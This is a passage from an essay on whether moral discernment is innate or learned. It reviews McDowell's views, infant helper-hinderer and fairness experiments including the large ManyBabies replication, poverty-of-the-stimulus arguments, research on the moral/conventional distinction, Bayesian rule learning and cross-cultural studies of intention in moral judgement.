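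The remaining reply is McDowell's view that people's shared responses may group the acts together even if nothing in the acts does. Tsu illustrates it with an elderly man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. Chinese people would recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common and still not know why anyone calls them pious. He would first have to learn how Chinese people see their parents.

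McDowell also argued that a hidden rule would make learning no easier to understand. A pupil who is shown what to do in a few cases, and told a little about why, can then handle new cases correctly. This is remarkable, but it is at least as remarkable if she has to guess, from the same few cases, a universal formula that her teacher couldn't state either. McDowell preferred to say that, given common human nature and a shared way of life, such teaching changes which similarities the pupil notices.

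Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right that some pattern exists, since a child who judges new acts reliably must be responding to something about them. But describing the pattern without moral words might require a list of combinations of facts too long for anyone to learn or use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides generally agree that such a list would not count as a moral principle, partly because it would explain nothing. McDowell can accept that a pattern exists because, as Tsu notes, he claimed only that there need not be one in the acts themselves.

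Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a wise person can judge reliably across the full range of new situations only if a limited number of features matter and a limited number of conditions can cancel them in regular ways. Some critics reply that moral wisdom is a skill, which can work in many situations and still fail in utterly unfamiliar ones. That seems true of the wisest people anyone has met, so their skill is not evidence for a rule that covers every case.

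None of this shows that discernment is acquired. McDowell says that his paper hardly discusses how people acquire virtue. Jackson (2016), who is not Frank Jackson, thinks it would be a serious objection to views like Dancy's if they could not explain moral education, and he proposes to borrow an account from John Dewey. McDowell's few remarks on teaching are rather close to a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because he admits that the instruction is sparse and appeals to common human nature to explain why it works. That nature might include only a general sense of similarity, which also helps children learn to tell dogs from cats. It might equally include a readiness to notice helping and harming in particular, in which case Mencius would be partly right about how people come to be kind, even if no rule captures what kind people see.

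## What the experiments with infants show

Psychologists have tested whether infants are disposed to notice helping and harming. Six-month-olds can't say what they think of others, so experimenters infer it from what they reach for or look at. Many use a helper–hinderer task, in which infants watch one character help a third and another hinder it, and the experimenters measure which of the two the infants prefer. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, made the task famous.

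### A circle on a hill

In their version, a red circle with eyes tries to climb a steep hill. Twice it gets partway up and falls back to the bottom. On the third attempt, either one character bumps it up to the top or another bumps it back down. The infant watches the two endings repeatedly until her attention has dropped by a set amount, which psychologists call habituation. She then chooses between the helper and the hinderer by reaching for one.

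All 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper, as did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds. If the six-month-olds had chosen at random, all 12 would have picked the helper in only about one in 4,000 such experiments, so chance is a poor explanation.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom checked whether the infants simply liked things that push upwards. When characters pushed an inert object up or down the hill, infants showed no preference between them. In another test, infants chose the helper over a neutral character, which had neither helped nor hindered, and chose the neutral character over the hinderer, so they seemed both to like the helper and to dislike the hinderer.

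The infants had never met these characters and got nothing from them. Hutcheson had no evidence of such disinterested approval in anyone too young to follow a story. In *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, Hamlin argued for an innate "moral core" that stays essentially intact for life and constrains how later experience affects moral development. That is a broad conclusion to draw from which of two puppets a baby picks, and even a six-month-old's choice may have been shaped by half a year of being fed, comforted and sometimes ignored.

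### The bounce

In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), the psychologist Damian Scarf and his colleagues pointed out that the climber in the original films bounced up and down when it reached the top with the helper's aid. Infants might enjoy the bouncing and come to like whichever character they had seen with it, much as James Mill thought a child comes to dislike lying because scolding goes with it. Scarf's group varied when the climber bounced and reported that infants were drawn to whichever character accompanied the bounce, even the hinderer. If so, the infants didn't need to understand that anybody was helping.

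Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that tested whether infants' preference depends on the bounce or on a social cue, the climber's gaze towards the top of the hill. She concluded that the gaze drives the preference. She proposed that an infant who can't tell where the climber wants to go can't see a push as help.

This is a reasonable answer to Scarf, but it makes the effect look fragile. If infants stop preferring the helper when a puppet's eyes point the wrong way, other laboratories could easily miss the effect. A defender could also explain away almost any failure to replicate by finding a similar detail.

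### Other laboratories

Hamlin and Wynn reported in 2011 that Hamlin's own laboratory had repeated the finding with somewhat younger infants and two new scenes. In one scene, a puppet tries to open a box with a toy inside, and 75% of nine-month-olds chose the puppet that helped. In the other, a puppet drops its ball, and one character returns it while another runs off with it. Five-month-olds reached for the character that returned it.

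Outside laboratories had less success. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried the box scene twice with different experimenters and did not reproduce the preference either time. In the first attempt, they followed the published method as closely as they could. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, then showed animated films of the hill scene to 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months. Half of the infants reached for the helper.

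In 2018, Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian pooled the published and unpublished results they could find. Across these studies, 68% of infants and toddlers chose the character who behaved better. After correcting for researchers' tendency to publish positive results more often than null ones, they put the figure at 64%. The original hill experiment found 93% across its two age groups. If the true rate is 64%, an experiment with 32 infants will fail to find a significant preference more than half the time, so a null result from a study as small as Schlingloff's doesn't settle much.

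ManyBabies, a group that runs the same experiment in many laboratories at once, therefore repeated the hill experiment on a much larger scale. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported the results in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). The group registered its plan in advance and tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old in 37 laboratories on five continents. The results are based on 567 of these infants. Some infants saw the helper and hinderer, while others saw characters push an inanimate object up or down the hill.

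In the social version, 149 of 302 infants (49.34%) chose the helper. In the control, 148 of 265 (55.85%) chose the character that pushed upwards. Neither figure differed significantly from chance, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. The margin of error for the social version is about six percentage points either way, so its result is hard to reconcile even with the corrected estimate of 64%, at least for this scene and this age.

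Lucca and colleagues concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or doesn't exist. I think that is right, but I'm cautious because they excluded 451 infants, more than four in ten of those they tested, and used only the hill scene. A preference could still appear in another scene, such as the one with the ball.

*Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) corrects a sentence saying that infants who habituated, meaning they watched until they were bored, were more likely to choose the helper. That sentence had suggested a way to explain away the overall result, because perhaps only those infants had taken the scene in. In fact, the effect described only the control condition, where there was nobody to help. The mistake came from how the two conditions were coded in an exploratory analysis. Correcting it doesn't change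 the main percentages, but it removes the support for that explanation.

### Five days old

The youngest infants in this research were less than a week old. Geraci, Surian and colleagues, including Hamlin, tested them at a hospital in Catania for *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025). Each newborn sat on a parent's lap facing two films, which played side by side for up to a minute, then again with the sides swapped. The experimenters timed how long the newborn looked at each film.

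In the first experiment, both films showed two faceless grey balls. In one film, a ball moved towards the other ball and stopped beside it, while in the second film it came near and then backed away. The second experiment used a simplified hill. A ball halfway up a slope tried twice to move higher and slipped back each time, and then a second ball pushed it to the top or the bottom. Control versions kept the second ball's movements, but the first ball never moved by itself. When the experimenters showed the films to adults, nearly all described the social versions in social terms, and few described the control versions that way. A third experiment repeated the helping and hindering films with a new group of babies.

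| Films | Time on approach or helping | Time on avoidance or hindering | Babies who looked longer at approach or helping | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 | 0.88 |
| Control with an inert ball | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 | −0.02 |
| Helping and hindering | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 | 1.53 |
| Control with an inert ball | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 | −0.45 |
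| Helping and hindering, repeated | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 | 1.31 |

The effect size expresses the difference in looking relative to how much it varied, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

Geraci and colleagues make a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument from these results. Babies learn some sounds and tastes in the womb, but they can't see one thing push another up a slope there. After birth, they see people approach and move away, but an approaching adult may cuddle them or prick their heel with a needle, so approach doesn't reliably predict something pleasant. They are very unlikely to have seen anything like the hill scene. If the results hold up, they are better evidence for something unlearned than the 2007 experiment was.

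These results may not replicate. Each condition had only 18 babies, all from one Italian hospital, and large effects in small samples often shrink when someone repeats the experiment. The experimenters excluded another 27 babies for reasons such as crying or looking almost entirely to one side. They had also planned to repeat the control for the helping films, but Geraci moved to another university and lost access to newborns. So the evidence that babies responded to the helping, rather than to the movement, comes from one group of 18.

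Oddly, that group also looked longer on the first showing at the ball pushing the inert one *down*, for 22.8 seconds against 12.9. The direction of the push seems to have affected them even though there was nobody to hinder. The babies in the same experiment who saw real helping and hindering had a preference only on the first showing, and by the second they looked about equally at both films. In the repeat experiment, the preference didn't fade this way.

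The films differ in motion as well as in kindness. The helper moves in the direction the climber is trying to go, while the hinderer moves against it. Geraci and colleagues concede that newborns may have preferred to watch balls that move in step. They distinguish acting *with* someone from acting *for* someone, and admit that the two will be hard to separate in films simple enough for a newborn.

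### Reaching and looking

The ManyBabies infants were tested on reaching, while the newborns were tested only on looking. This difference might explain why five-day-olds seem to do better than eight-month-olds, though reaching and looking also show different things.

An infant who reaches makes a definite choice between the characters. But she has to pick one even if she has no preference or is only going by its colour or the side it is on, and each infant provides only one data point. She also has to remember what each character did, because she chooses after the show has ended. Very young infants can't reach reliably, and in the ball scene, three-month-olds showed their preference for the helper only by looking.

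Looking needs less skill and gives a measurement in seconds, but it is harder to interpret because infants look longer both at things they like and at things that surprise them. If an infant looks longer at a helper sitting next to a hinderer, experimenters usually say that she prefers the helper. If she looks longer at somebody dividing strawberries unequally, they usually say that she expected an equal division. Each interpretation may be right, but looking time alone isn't enough to distinguish preference from surprise.

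This matters for the newborns, who were looking at two events and not at two characters at rest. They might have found helping more pleasant, more surprising or easier to follow, though surprise seems unlikely in babies who have had so little time to form expectations. Nobody gave them a choice between the helper and the hinderer afterwards, and the two were identical grey balls anyway, so the experiment shows that the newborns told two films apart but not that they thought better of the helper.

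Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, measured looking in a way that avoids part of this problem. They tested infants at home over video calls. A bear puppet dropped its ball, and one rabbit always rolled it back while another always ran off with it. After the infants had watched each rabbit four times, the two rabbits appeared side by side while a recorded voice asked, "Who do you like?" The infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper. Their looking was measured after the shows had ended, so they must have remembered something about the rabbits.

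The second experiment introduced one exception. One rabbit behaved the same way in all five of its shows, while the other did the opposite four times and then did the same as the first in its fifth show. For example, an infant might see one rabbit steal the ball five times and the other return it four times and then steal it once. Anyone keeping even a rough count would still prefer the second rabbit.

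The results of this experiment were mixed. In the analysis that Woo and colleagues had originally planned, infants looked significantly longer at the rabbit that had helped more. But this analysis didn't account for the fact that a baby looking at one rabbit can't be looking at the other. When they measured each infant's share of looking instead, the more helpful rabbit got 54%, which was not significantly different from an even split. Only 27 of the 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit. The infants also didn't look noticeably longer when a rabbit changed its behaviour, so any who did prefer the more helpful rabbit may not have noticed the exception.

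In a third experiment, the odd act came first, and infants showed no preference. Two earlier papers had also found that infants under about a year fail with inconsistent characters, though one found that infants of 15 to 18 months succeed.

This result is awkward both for people who think infants judge character and for people who think they only form associations, since four pleasant scenes and one unpleasant one should leave a better association than five unpleasant ones. The infants may just have had trouble keeping track. The rabbits also took turns in the first experiment, whereas this time Woo and colleagues had one rabbit finish all its performances before the other began. They meant this to make the task easier, but it could have made the rabbits harder to compare.

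Woo and colleagues acknowledge the ManyBabies result but still call infants' preference for helpers robust, citing pooled estimates such as Margoni and Surian's. That analysis appeared seven years before ManyBabies reported, so it can't include the ManyBabies infants. Woo and colleagues' own positive result with 24 infants is a reason to run the ball scene in many laboratories, with looking as the measure, before relying on that result.

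### Fair shares

In other experiments, infants watch somebody hand out food or toys. Luca Surian, Eugenio Parise and Alessandra Geraci review this work, including some of their own experiments, in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*. In a typical experiment, a cartoon animal divides strawberries between two others. Infants tend to look longer when one gets more than the other, which suggests that they expected equal shares. When they can choose between characters, they tend to reach for the one who divided things equally.

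Infants seem to care about what one character does to others, and not just about whether the portions match. To test whether a liking for symmetry could explain infants' reactions, some experimenters uncovered portions that were already in place, without anyone handing them out. Infants did not look longer at unequal ones. In other controls, the recipients were inert, and infants did not favour the character who treated them alike.

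In an experiment by Strid and Meristo, a character gave one strawberry to one of two recipients, then tried and failed to deliver another. In one version it was trying to give the second strawberry to the recipient who had none, and in the other to the recipient who already had one. Ten-month-olds looked longer when a third party approached the character who had tried to be unfair. Since the outcome was the same in both versions, they must have been responding to what the character was trying to do. Geraci and Surian found that even four-month-olds looked more at the character who had tried to share equally.

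In their second year, children also seem to take account of effort. They expect someone who did her share of a job to get more than someone who didn't, unless the person giving the reward can't know who worked.

Some findings don't look much like fairness, though. When there isn't enough to go round, toddlers expect people to favour their own group. They also look longer when someone favours a subordinate character over a dominant one, as if they expected the powerful to get more, although the reviewers suggest that they may instead be waiting to see how the dominant character will react. Adults can expect favouritism without approving of it. If toddlers expect favouritism in one scene and equality in another, they may be learning how people usually behave, and their surprise at an unequal division needn't mean that they object.

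*Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* distinguishes a preference or an expectation from a sense that somebody *ought* to act in a certain way, and offers some evidence for the latter. Fifteen-month-olds who heard praise while looking at a fair and an unfair distributor looked longer at the unfair one, perhaps because the praise didn't suit it. But when they heard scolding, they showed no preference, although by the same reasoning they should have looked longer at the fair one. This interpretation also treats a longer look at the unfair distributor as a sign that infants know it is unfair, whereas in other experiments researchers treat a longer look at the fair one as a sign that infants like it.

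### Liking or judging

Even if later studies prove that infants prefer helpers, this preference would count as moral discrimination only if the infants were responding to kindness itself rather than to something that usually accompanies it. They wouldn't need to know any principle.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom introduced their experiment by pointing out that social animals benefit from knowing who may help them and who may harm them. An infant who has gained nothing from the helper so far could therefore still reach for it because it looks like a useful companion. Adults who prefer a generous landlord to a mean one aren't necessarily making a moral judgement either. Hutcheson's opponents would have welcomed this explanation. Locke could also accept a mere liking for helpers, since he allowed inborn inclinations and denied only inborn principles.

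Elizabeth Spelke and Lindsey Powell have suggested that infants like characters who align themselves with others, by copying them or taking up their goals. Infants seem to like a character who copies another's dance steps, for example, even though copying isn't an act of kindness. Experiments on intentions are the best way to separate this explanation from a moral one, because two characters can be equally involved with a third while one means well and the other means harm. According to Geraci and colleagues, the few experiments of this kind support a moral interpretation, but they are complicated, and most tested infants near the end of their first year or older, who have had plenty of time to learn.

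Another experiment by Meristo and Surian comes closer to showing approval. Ten-month-olds looked longer when a character who had watched someone share things out unfairly rewarded him than when the character rewarded fair sharing, suggesting that they expected fair sharing to be rewarded. They showed no such expectation when the character couldn't have seen the sharing. An infant who only wanted a useful companion would have no particular reason to care whom somebody else rewards. This is still an expectation about what people will do, but it concerns how they treat someone who has behaved badly.

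Some evidence also suggests that early abilities lead to later moral judgement. Beate Sodian and colleagues found that children who understood at seven months that actions have goals were better at judging people by their intentions when they were five. An empiricist can accept this too, because understanding goals isn't specific to morality. The psychologist Susan Carey doubts that evolution gave people a detector for justice, just as she doubts that it gave them one for electrons.

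### Whether infants could have learned it

Deon Benton and Candace Lapan proposed in *Moral masters or moral apprentices?* (2022) that infants could come to favour helpers through general learning, without inborn knowledge of morality. For example, an infant who has often seen a struggle end happily after someone joined in might carry that association over to a puppet she has never seen before. Their model is connectionist, meaning a simulated network of simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker with experience.

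A working model of this kind would show that innate moral knowledge isn't necessary to explain the preference. It wouldn't show that infants learn this way, because programmers choose the network's experience, and a real baby may get less of it or a different kind. The same applies to Scarf's explanation, which relies only on the few minutes of bouncing that infants see during the experiment.

The newborn study could seriously weaken learning accounts if an independent laboratory repeated it with the control condition and newborns still preferred helping in films where the hinderer moved in step with the climber as much as the helper did. Five days would be too little time for a network to learn the difference from ordinary life. If the films also gave both characters the same bounces and collisions, Scarf's explanation would fail too.

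If newborns liked any pair of balls moving in step, whether or not one helped the other, that could count against an innate preference for helpers, because what they had would be unlearned but not moral. It would also be a problem if infants preferred helpers only after seeing a lot of successful help at home, or if a few minutes of pleasant scenes could reliably make them prefer hinderers. The ManyBabies result is less damaging because an innate ability can appear late. A nativist can accept that infants under ten and a half months don't prefer helpers, but she then loses the main reason for studying infants.

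Nobody can raise a baby without any experience of other people, but experimenters have done something close to this with chicks, by keeping them from seeing anything relevant before the test. Geraci and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which female chicks seemed to avoid an aggressive character more than its victim. If so, the chicks could tell an attacker from its victim without having learned to, which nobody has shown as clearly in human infants, though few people would call chickens moral because of it.

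## Whether a child's experience is enough to teach moral distinctions

If infants don't prefer helpers, as the largest experiment suggests, nativists have to rely more on evidence from children of three or four, who have had years to learn from other people. Nativists can grant that these children have learned a lot, but they then need a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which would show that the children's experience isn't enough to teach them the moral distinctions they make.

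### The argument and its premises

Nativists borrow this argument from Chomsky's linguistics. Applied to morality, it has three premises:

1. Children of a certain age draw a particular moral distinction.
2. What they have seen and heard by then fits many other distinctions equally well.
3. General-purpose learning could not pick out the right distinction from that evidence.

If all three are true, children must be born with something specific to morality that narrows the choice. Prinz rejects the conclusion but thinks nativists should be making this kind of argument.

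Susan Dwyer applied the argument in 1999 to the distinction between moral rules, such as one against hitting, and conventional rules, such as one against wearing pyjamas to school. As Prinz reports her case, children start to show that they see the distinction when they are between two and three years old, although parents punish breaches of both kinds of rule and never explain the difference. Children all over the world also end up with the distinction, even though parents bring them up in very different ways. In *Mind Your Morals* (2008), Dwyer adds that moral capacities develop whether or not a child gets much explicit instruction or grows up in a religious culture. She accepts that family and society influence which moral judgements a child makes, but denies that they explain the child's ability to make any.

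In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), a reply to Chandra Sripada, Mikhail applies the argument to more complicated moral knowledge. In Mikhail's view, Sripada treats morality as a list of simple commands such as "share your toys". Adults could teach a child such a list. He thinks that even young children's moral knowledge is more like a legal code, with unconscious theories of crime, contract and agency that nobody has taught them. Knowledge this complicated would be harder to explain by teaching, but it is also harder to show that a three-year-old has it.

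### Hitting and wearing pyjamas

Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana and their colleagues produced most of the evidence that young children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that Turiel was arguing against his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg believed that for children under about six, "wrong" means little more than "likely to get you punished". If so, they should treat all rules alike.

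From the 1970s onwards, Turiel's group told children short stories about familiar misdeeds. In some stories, a child hit somebody, stole something or destroyed another child's belongings. In others, a child chewed gum in class or called the teacher by her first name. The experimenters asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country.

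By their fourth birthday, and often earlier, most children answered differently about the two kinds of misdeed. They said hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, and wrong in other places too, because it hurts someone. They thought chewing gum would be fine with the teacher's permission, and explained the rule against it by what people expect or what the teacher had ordered. This was strong evidence against Kohlberg. Researchers later found the same pattern in children and adults of several nationalities and religions, and Smetana and her colleagues found it in abused and neglected children.

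Children who are hit by adults are good evidence for Dwyer's view, since those adults are hardly teaching them that hitting is wrong. But these children also know what being hit feels like, and on Turiel's own theory that knowledge matters a great deal.

Turiel, who is not a nativist, thinks children can work out the distinction by general reasoning, without being taught it. Suppose a girl sees a boy push another child off a swing and hit him. She knows from experience that being hit hurts. She compares what happened with what would have happened if the boy had left the other child alone, finds the second outcome better, and concludes that people shouldn't hit each other. But wearing pyjamas to school hurts no one, so she can only learn from other people that the school forbids it.

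The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this account doesn't explain why the girl should prefer the outcome in which somebody *else* is unhurt. Also, "people ought not to hit" doesn't follow from "it would be better if he were unhurt", so she must be relying on another premise or another kind of inference.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed in 2002 that children learn both moral and conventional rules from other people, but treat rules against harm as special because the thought of someone suffering upsets them. If he was right, people should also treat a convention as moral when breaking it provokes a strong emotion, such as disgust. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his own water glass before drinking from it. As he predicted, they tended to think this wrong even if the host allowed it. But when Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment,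 71% of participants thought that the spitting affected the other guests badly, and these participants were more likely to condemn it regardless of the host's permission. They may therefore have been thinking about harm.

### Whether children really draw this distinction

Other critics doubt that there is a single, universal distinction here for anyone to be born with.

In a well-known challenge published in 1993, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about acts meant to be offensive but harmless, such as a family eating its pet dog after a car had killed it. They asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether somebody should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be a bad custom in a foreign country where it was common. People in Recife, the poorer and less westernised of the Brazilian cities, were more likely than people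 in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral wrongs. However, poorer people did so more than richer people in all three cities, and wealth and status made much more difference than location.

Turiel's group replied that people want breaches of mere conventions punished too, so the question about punishment doesn't identify a moral judgement. Haidt and his colleagues also hadn't asked whether an authority's permission would make the act acceptable. This was a fair criticism, but Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues have since asked questions much closer to Turiel's, and people still gave the "moral" answers about many acts they considered harmless.

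Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, looked for harmful acts that people would excuse if an authority allowed them. They noticed that earlier experiments had used only playground misdeeds, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They used a website to present a wider range of stories to 1,635 adults, each of whom judged one story and then a changed version of it.

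| Act | Said it was OK when permitted | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

On Turiel's account, permission should make little difference to any of these. It made a large difference to the first three, although in four of the six cases most people still condemned the act when an authority allowed it. Permission may also have changed what people assumed about the situation. If the Pentagon allows rough treatment in commando training, readers may assume it has a good military reason and that the trainees knew what they were signing up for. Some of those who changed their verdict could therefore have been weighing the harm against its benefits, without thinking that the Pentagon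 decides what is wrong.

*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports a similar result outside rich countries. Adults in five small-scale societies and two large ones tended to condemn a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities accepted it.

Kelly and colleagues and the seven-society study tested only adults, who may have learned to make exceptions that children don't. Two less famous findings about children are more damaging to Dwyer. When Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker chose conventional misdeeds that children considered as serious as the moral ones, the children stopped distinguishing between the two kinds. Children in the usual experiments may therefore have been responding mostly to how bad each misdeed was, which they could have learned from how angry it makes adults. Fitton and Dowker reported this only in a conference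 paper, so it deserves less weight than the published studies. Mordecai Nisan's study of traditional Arab villages in Israel, which Kelly and colleagues cite, found that children gave most of the "moral" answers about every misdeed he tested, including calling a teacher by his first name and boys and girls bathing together. If he is right, some children do not draw the distinction that Dwyer says children everywhere draw.

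A nativist could make a simpler claim, that people are born with a rough prohibition on harming others. Royzman and colleagues suggest this, and think the prohibition gives some of the rules people later learn an authority that no teacher can cancel. The children Nisan studied disagreed with American children about bathing, but both groups condemned acts that hurt people. The simpler claim fits the evidence better than Dwyer's, but it is much closer to the view of several empiricists, who accept an inborn dislike of others' suffering.

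### What adults show without explaining

Prinz is willing to assume that the distinction between moral and conventional rules is real, but he denies that children have too little evidence to learn it. Parents may never explain the distinction, but they react differently when children break each kind of rule. According to studies he cites, they tend to enforce moral rules by asserting their power and talking about rights, and conventional rules by reasoning about social order. Researchers have observed this with parents of three-year-olds, and have found that discipline differs between the two kinds of rule in Japan and India too. Children also learn the distinction from other children, who may laugh at a classmate in pyjamas but get angry at one who starts fights.

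This is good evidence that three-year-olds have something to learn from. It is weaker evidence about two-year-olds, because Prinz only presumes that their parents behave the same way. A girl could also learn from anger alone that hitting is *worse* than chewing gum, but not that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. To learn that, she would need to notice the reasons adults give. If her father says "you hurt him" about hitting and "we don't do that here" about gum, she could work out that the teacher's permission would make chewing gum acceptable but not hitting.

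Dwyer could answer that children also condemn acts nobody has ever scolded them for. They know that axe murder is wrong, for example, without having learned it from their own mistakes. Prinz replies that adults tell children not to hurt people, and that this rule covers axe murder. He predicts that children will be bad at guessing adults' opinions on matters such as sex or social rank, where no such simple rule exists. He challenges nativists to find a moral conclusion that children reach despite insufficient instruction, and says he knows of none.

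A child who grew up without any moral training would provide a more direct test. In 1799, a boy of about twelve came out of a forest in southern France, where he had apparently lived alone. A doctor named Jean Itard took charge of him and called him Victor. Itard wanted to know whether Victor had a sense of justice, so after Victor had worked well for two hours, Itard threw the boy's books around the room and dragged him towards a dark closet he had used for punishment. Victor normally accepted punishments he had earned, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard was delighted and called it "incontestable proof" that Victor could feel injustice.

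By the time Victor reacted violently, Itard had been punishing him for stealing for a long time, so this was not the reaction of an untrained child. Prinz adds that Victor expected praise and was attacked instead, and that even rats can react violently when punishment suddenly replaces a reward.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), accept that children's evidence is scant and ambiguous but argue that general learning can make good use of it. They ask why people take most moral rules to forbid *doing* something rather than letting it happen. A girl who hears "don't hit" takes the rule to cover only her own hitting. Nobody has told her that she may stand by while others hit each other, and her evidence fits equally well with a broader rule against letting anyone get hurt. Nativists could say that she was born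 expecting the narrower kind of rule.

Nichols and colleagues answer with Bayes's rule, which says how far evidence should change our confidence in a hypothesis. For two competing hypotheses, it says:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if the first is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the second is true)

The odds before the evidence come from each hypothesis's *prior*, meaning the probability we gave it to begin with.

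Suppose the narrow rule forbids 10 ways of hurting somebody, and the broad rule forbids those and 10 ways of letting somebody get hurt. The girl sees her teacher scold children five times, each time for one of the 10 ways of hurting somebody. Suppose each kind of act the rule forbids is equally likely to be the next one she sees punished. The probability that a particular scolding is for biting is then 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 20 under the broad rule. Each example is therefore twice as probable under the narrow rule, and all five together are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32, times as probable. If the girl began with no preference, she should now favour the narrow rule by 32 to 1.

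Psychologists who study how people learn words and concepts call this the *size principle*. When every example fits both rules, the narrower rule becomes more likely. The girl is learning from what she hasn't seen, because if the broad rule were true, it would be a strange coincidence that nobody had yet got into trouble for standing by. Even if she first thought the broad rule nine times as likely, she should now favour the narrow one by 32 to 9. But a single scolding for standing by would disprove the narrow rule.

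Nichols and colleagues gave adults examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and asked what else the rule forbade. After one example of somebody deliberately causing an outcome, people inferred that the rule forbade causing it but not merely allowing it. Nichols and colleagues also looked through recorded conversations between parents and young children, and found that the prohibitions were overwhelmingly about things the child did. Children therefore seem to get the kind of examples that would lead them to infer narrow rules by the size principle.

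In the nursery example, though, one scolding favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so people who are convinced by a single example probably leaned that way already. A nativist could say they were born with that leaning. Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols replied in 2017 that people learn to expect narrow rules because most of the rules they know are narrow. After Ayars and Nichols taught people three rules against *allowing* something, those people more often expected the next rule to be of that kind. This shows that experience can change the expectation, but not that the expectation originally came from experience.

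Nichols's book *Rational Rules* extends the approach to other assumptions, such as the belief that people may do whatever no rule expressly forbids. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) applies it to rules that hold for only one group. Other psychologists explain these rules by a tribal bias that makes young children expect each group to have its own. Partington and colleagues argue from experiments and computer modelling that this bias isn't necessary, because people who see evidence that fits a group-specific rule will infer one by ordinary statistical reasoning.

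### What the learner must already have

The size principle helps only if the examples are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. Parents can easily see one child hit another, but they may not notice a third child who could have stopped it. If they would have scolded only the hitter under either rule, the five scoldings are equally probable under both and can't help the girl tell the rules apart. To learn from them, she has to assume that adults would sometimes have punished bystanders if standing by were forbidden.

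A child also needs some rules to choose between. If she couldn't tell causing harm from allowing it, she could never consider a rule against only one of them. But this ability may not be specific to morality, since Cushman and Young found that the same distinction affects people's judgements about what caused an outcome.

The learner's priors matter even more. The size principle always favours the narrowest rule that fits, which may be absurd. Suppose the five scoldings were for hitting, biting, kicking, pinching and hair-pulling. The principle favours a rule that forbids exactly those five acts over the rule covering 10 by another 32 to 1, even though the narrower rule permits scratching. Children don't reason like that, presumably because they find such an arbitrary list unlikely from the start. An empiricist has to explain this preference without anything innate that is specific to morality.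 She could point out that children also ignore arbitrary lists when they learn words. A child who hears "dog" for five dogs doesn't conclude that the word applies only to those five.

Turiel's results are harder for the size principle to explain. Everything the girl knows about hitting and about chewing gum in class comes from one town. By the size principle, she should conclude that both are wrong only there, but children of her age say that hitting is wrong in other countries too. Nichols has suggested that people treat widespread agreement as a sign that something is wrong everywhere, but a three-year-old knows very little about what people in other countries agree on. Turiel's explanation is better, because the girl can see that a blow would hurt a child in any country. But it requires her to care that the child would be hurt, and no calculation about the size of rules can make her care.

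### Comparing societies

Comparing societies provides another test. If people are born with a moral distinction, it should appear in every society, but if they learn it, it should vary with what the adults around them do and say.

The distinction between harming someone on purpose and by accident is a good one to examine, because Mikhail's rules depend on it and children use it early. In *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, three- and four-year-olds tended to judge who was nicer or who deserved punishment by the characters' intentions. They relied on intentions less consistently when saying which character they liked, a judgment closer to what the infant experiments measure.

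*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* reviews experiments in which people in different places judged the same stories. One of these, by Rita McNamara and colleagues, included indigenous Fijians on Yasawa Island, whose society has a norm of treating other people's minds as opaque. The islanders judged accidental harm more harshly than Fijians of Indian descent or North Americans did. But when the experimenters prompted people to focus on the characters' thoughts, the islanders' judgements changed more than the other groups' did. The islanders could evidently take intentions into account, but perhaps didn't usually do so.

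H. Clark Barrett and colleagues carried out the largest study of this kind in 2016, in ten societies, eight of them small and traditional. Their stories included battery, theft and the poisoning of a well. People in every society gave some weight to intentions and excuses, but the amount varied greatly between societies and between kinds of wrong.

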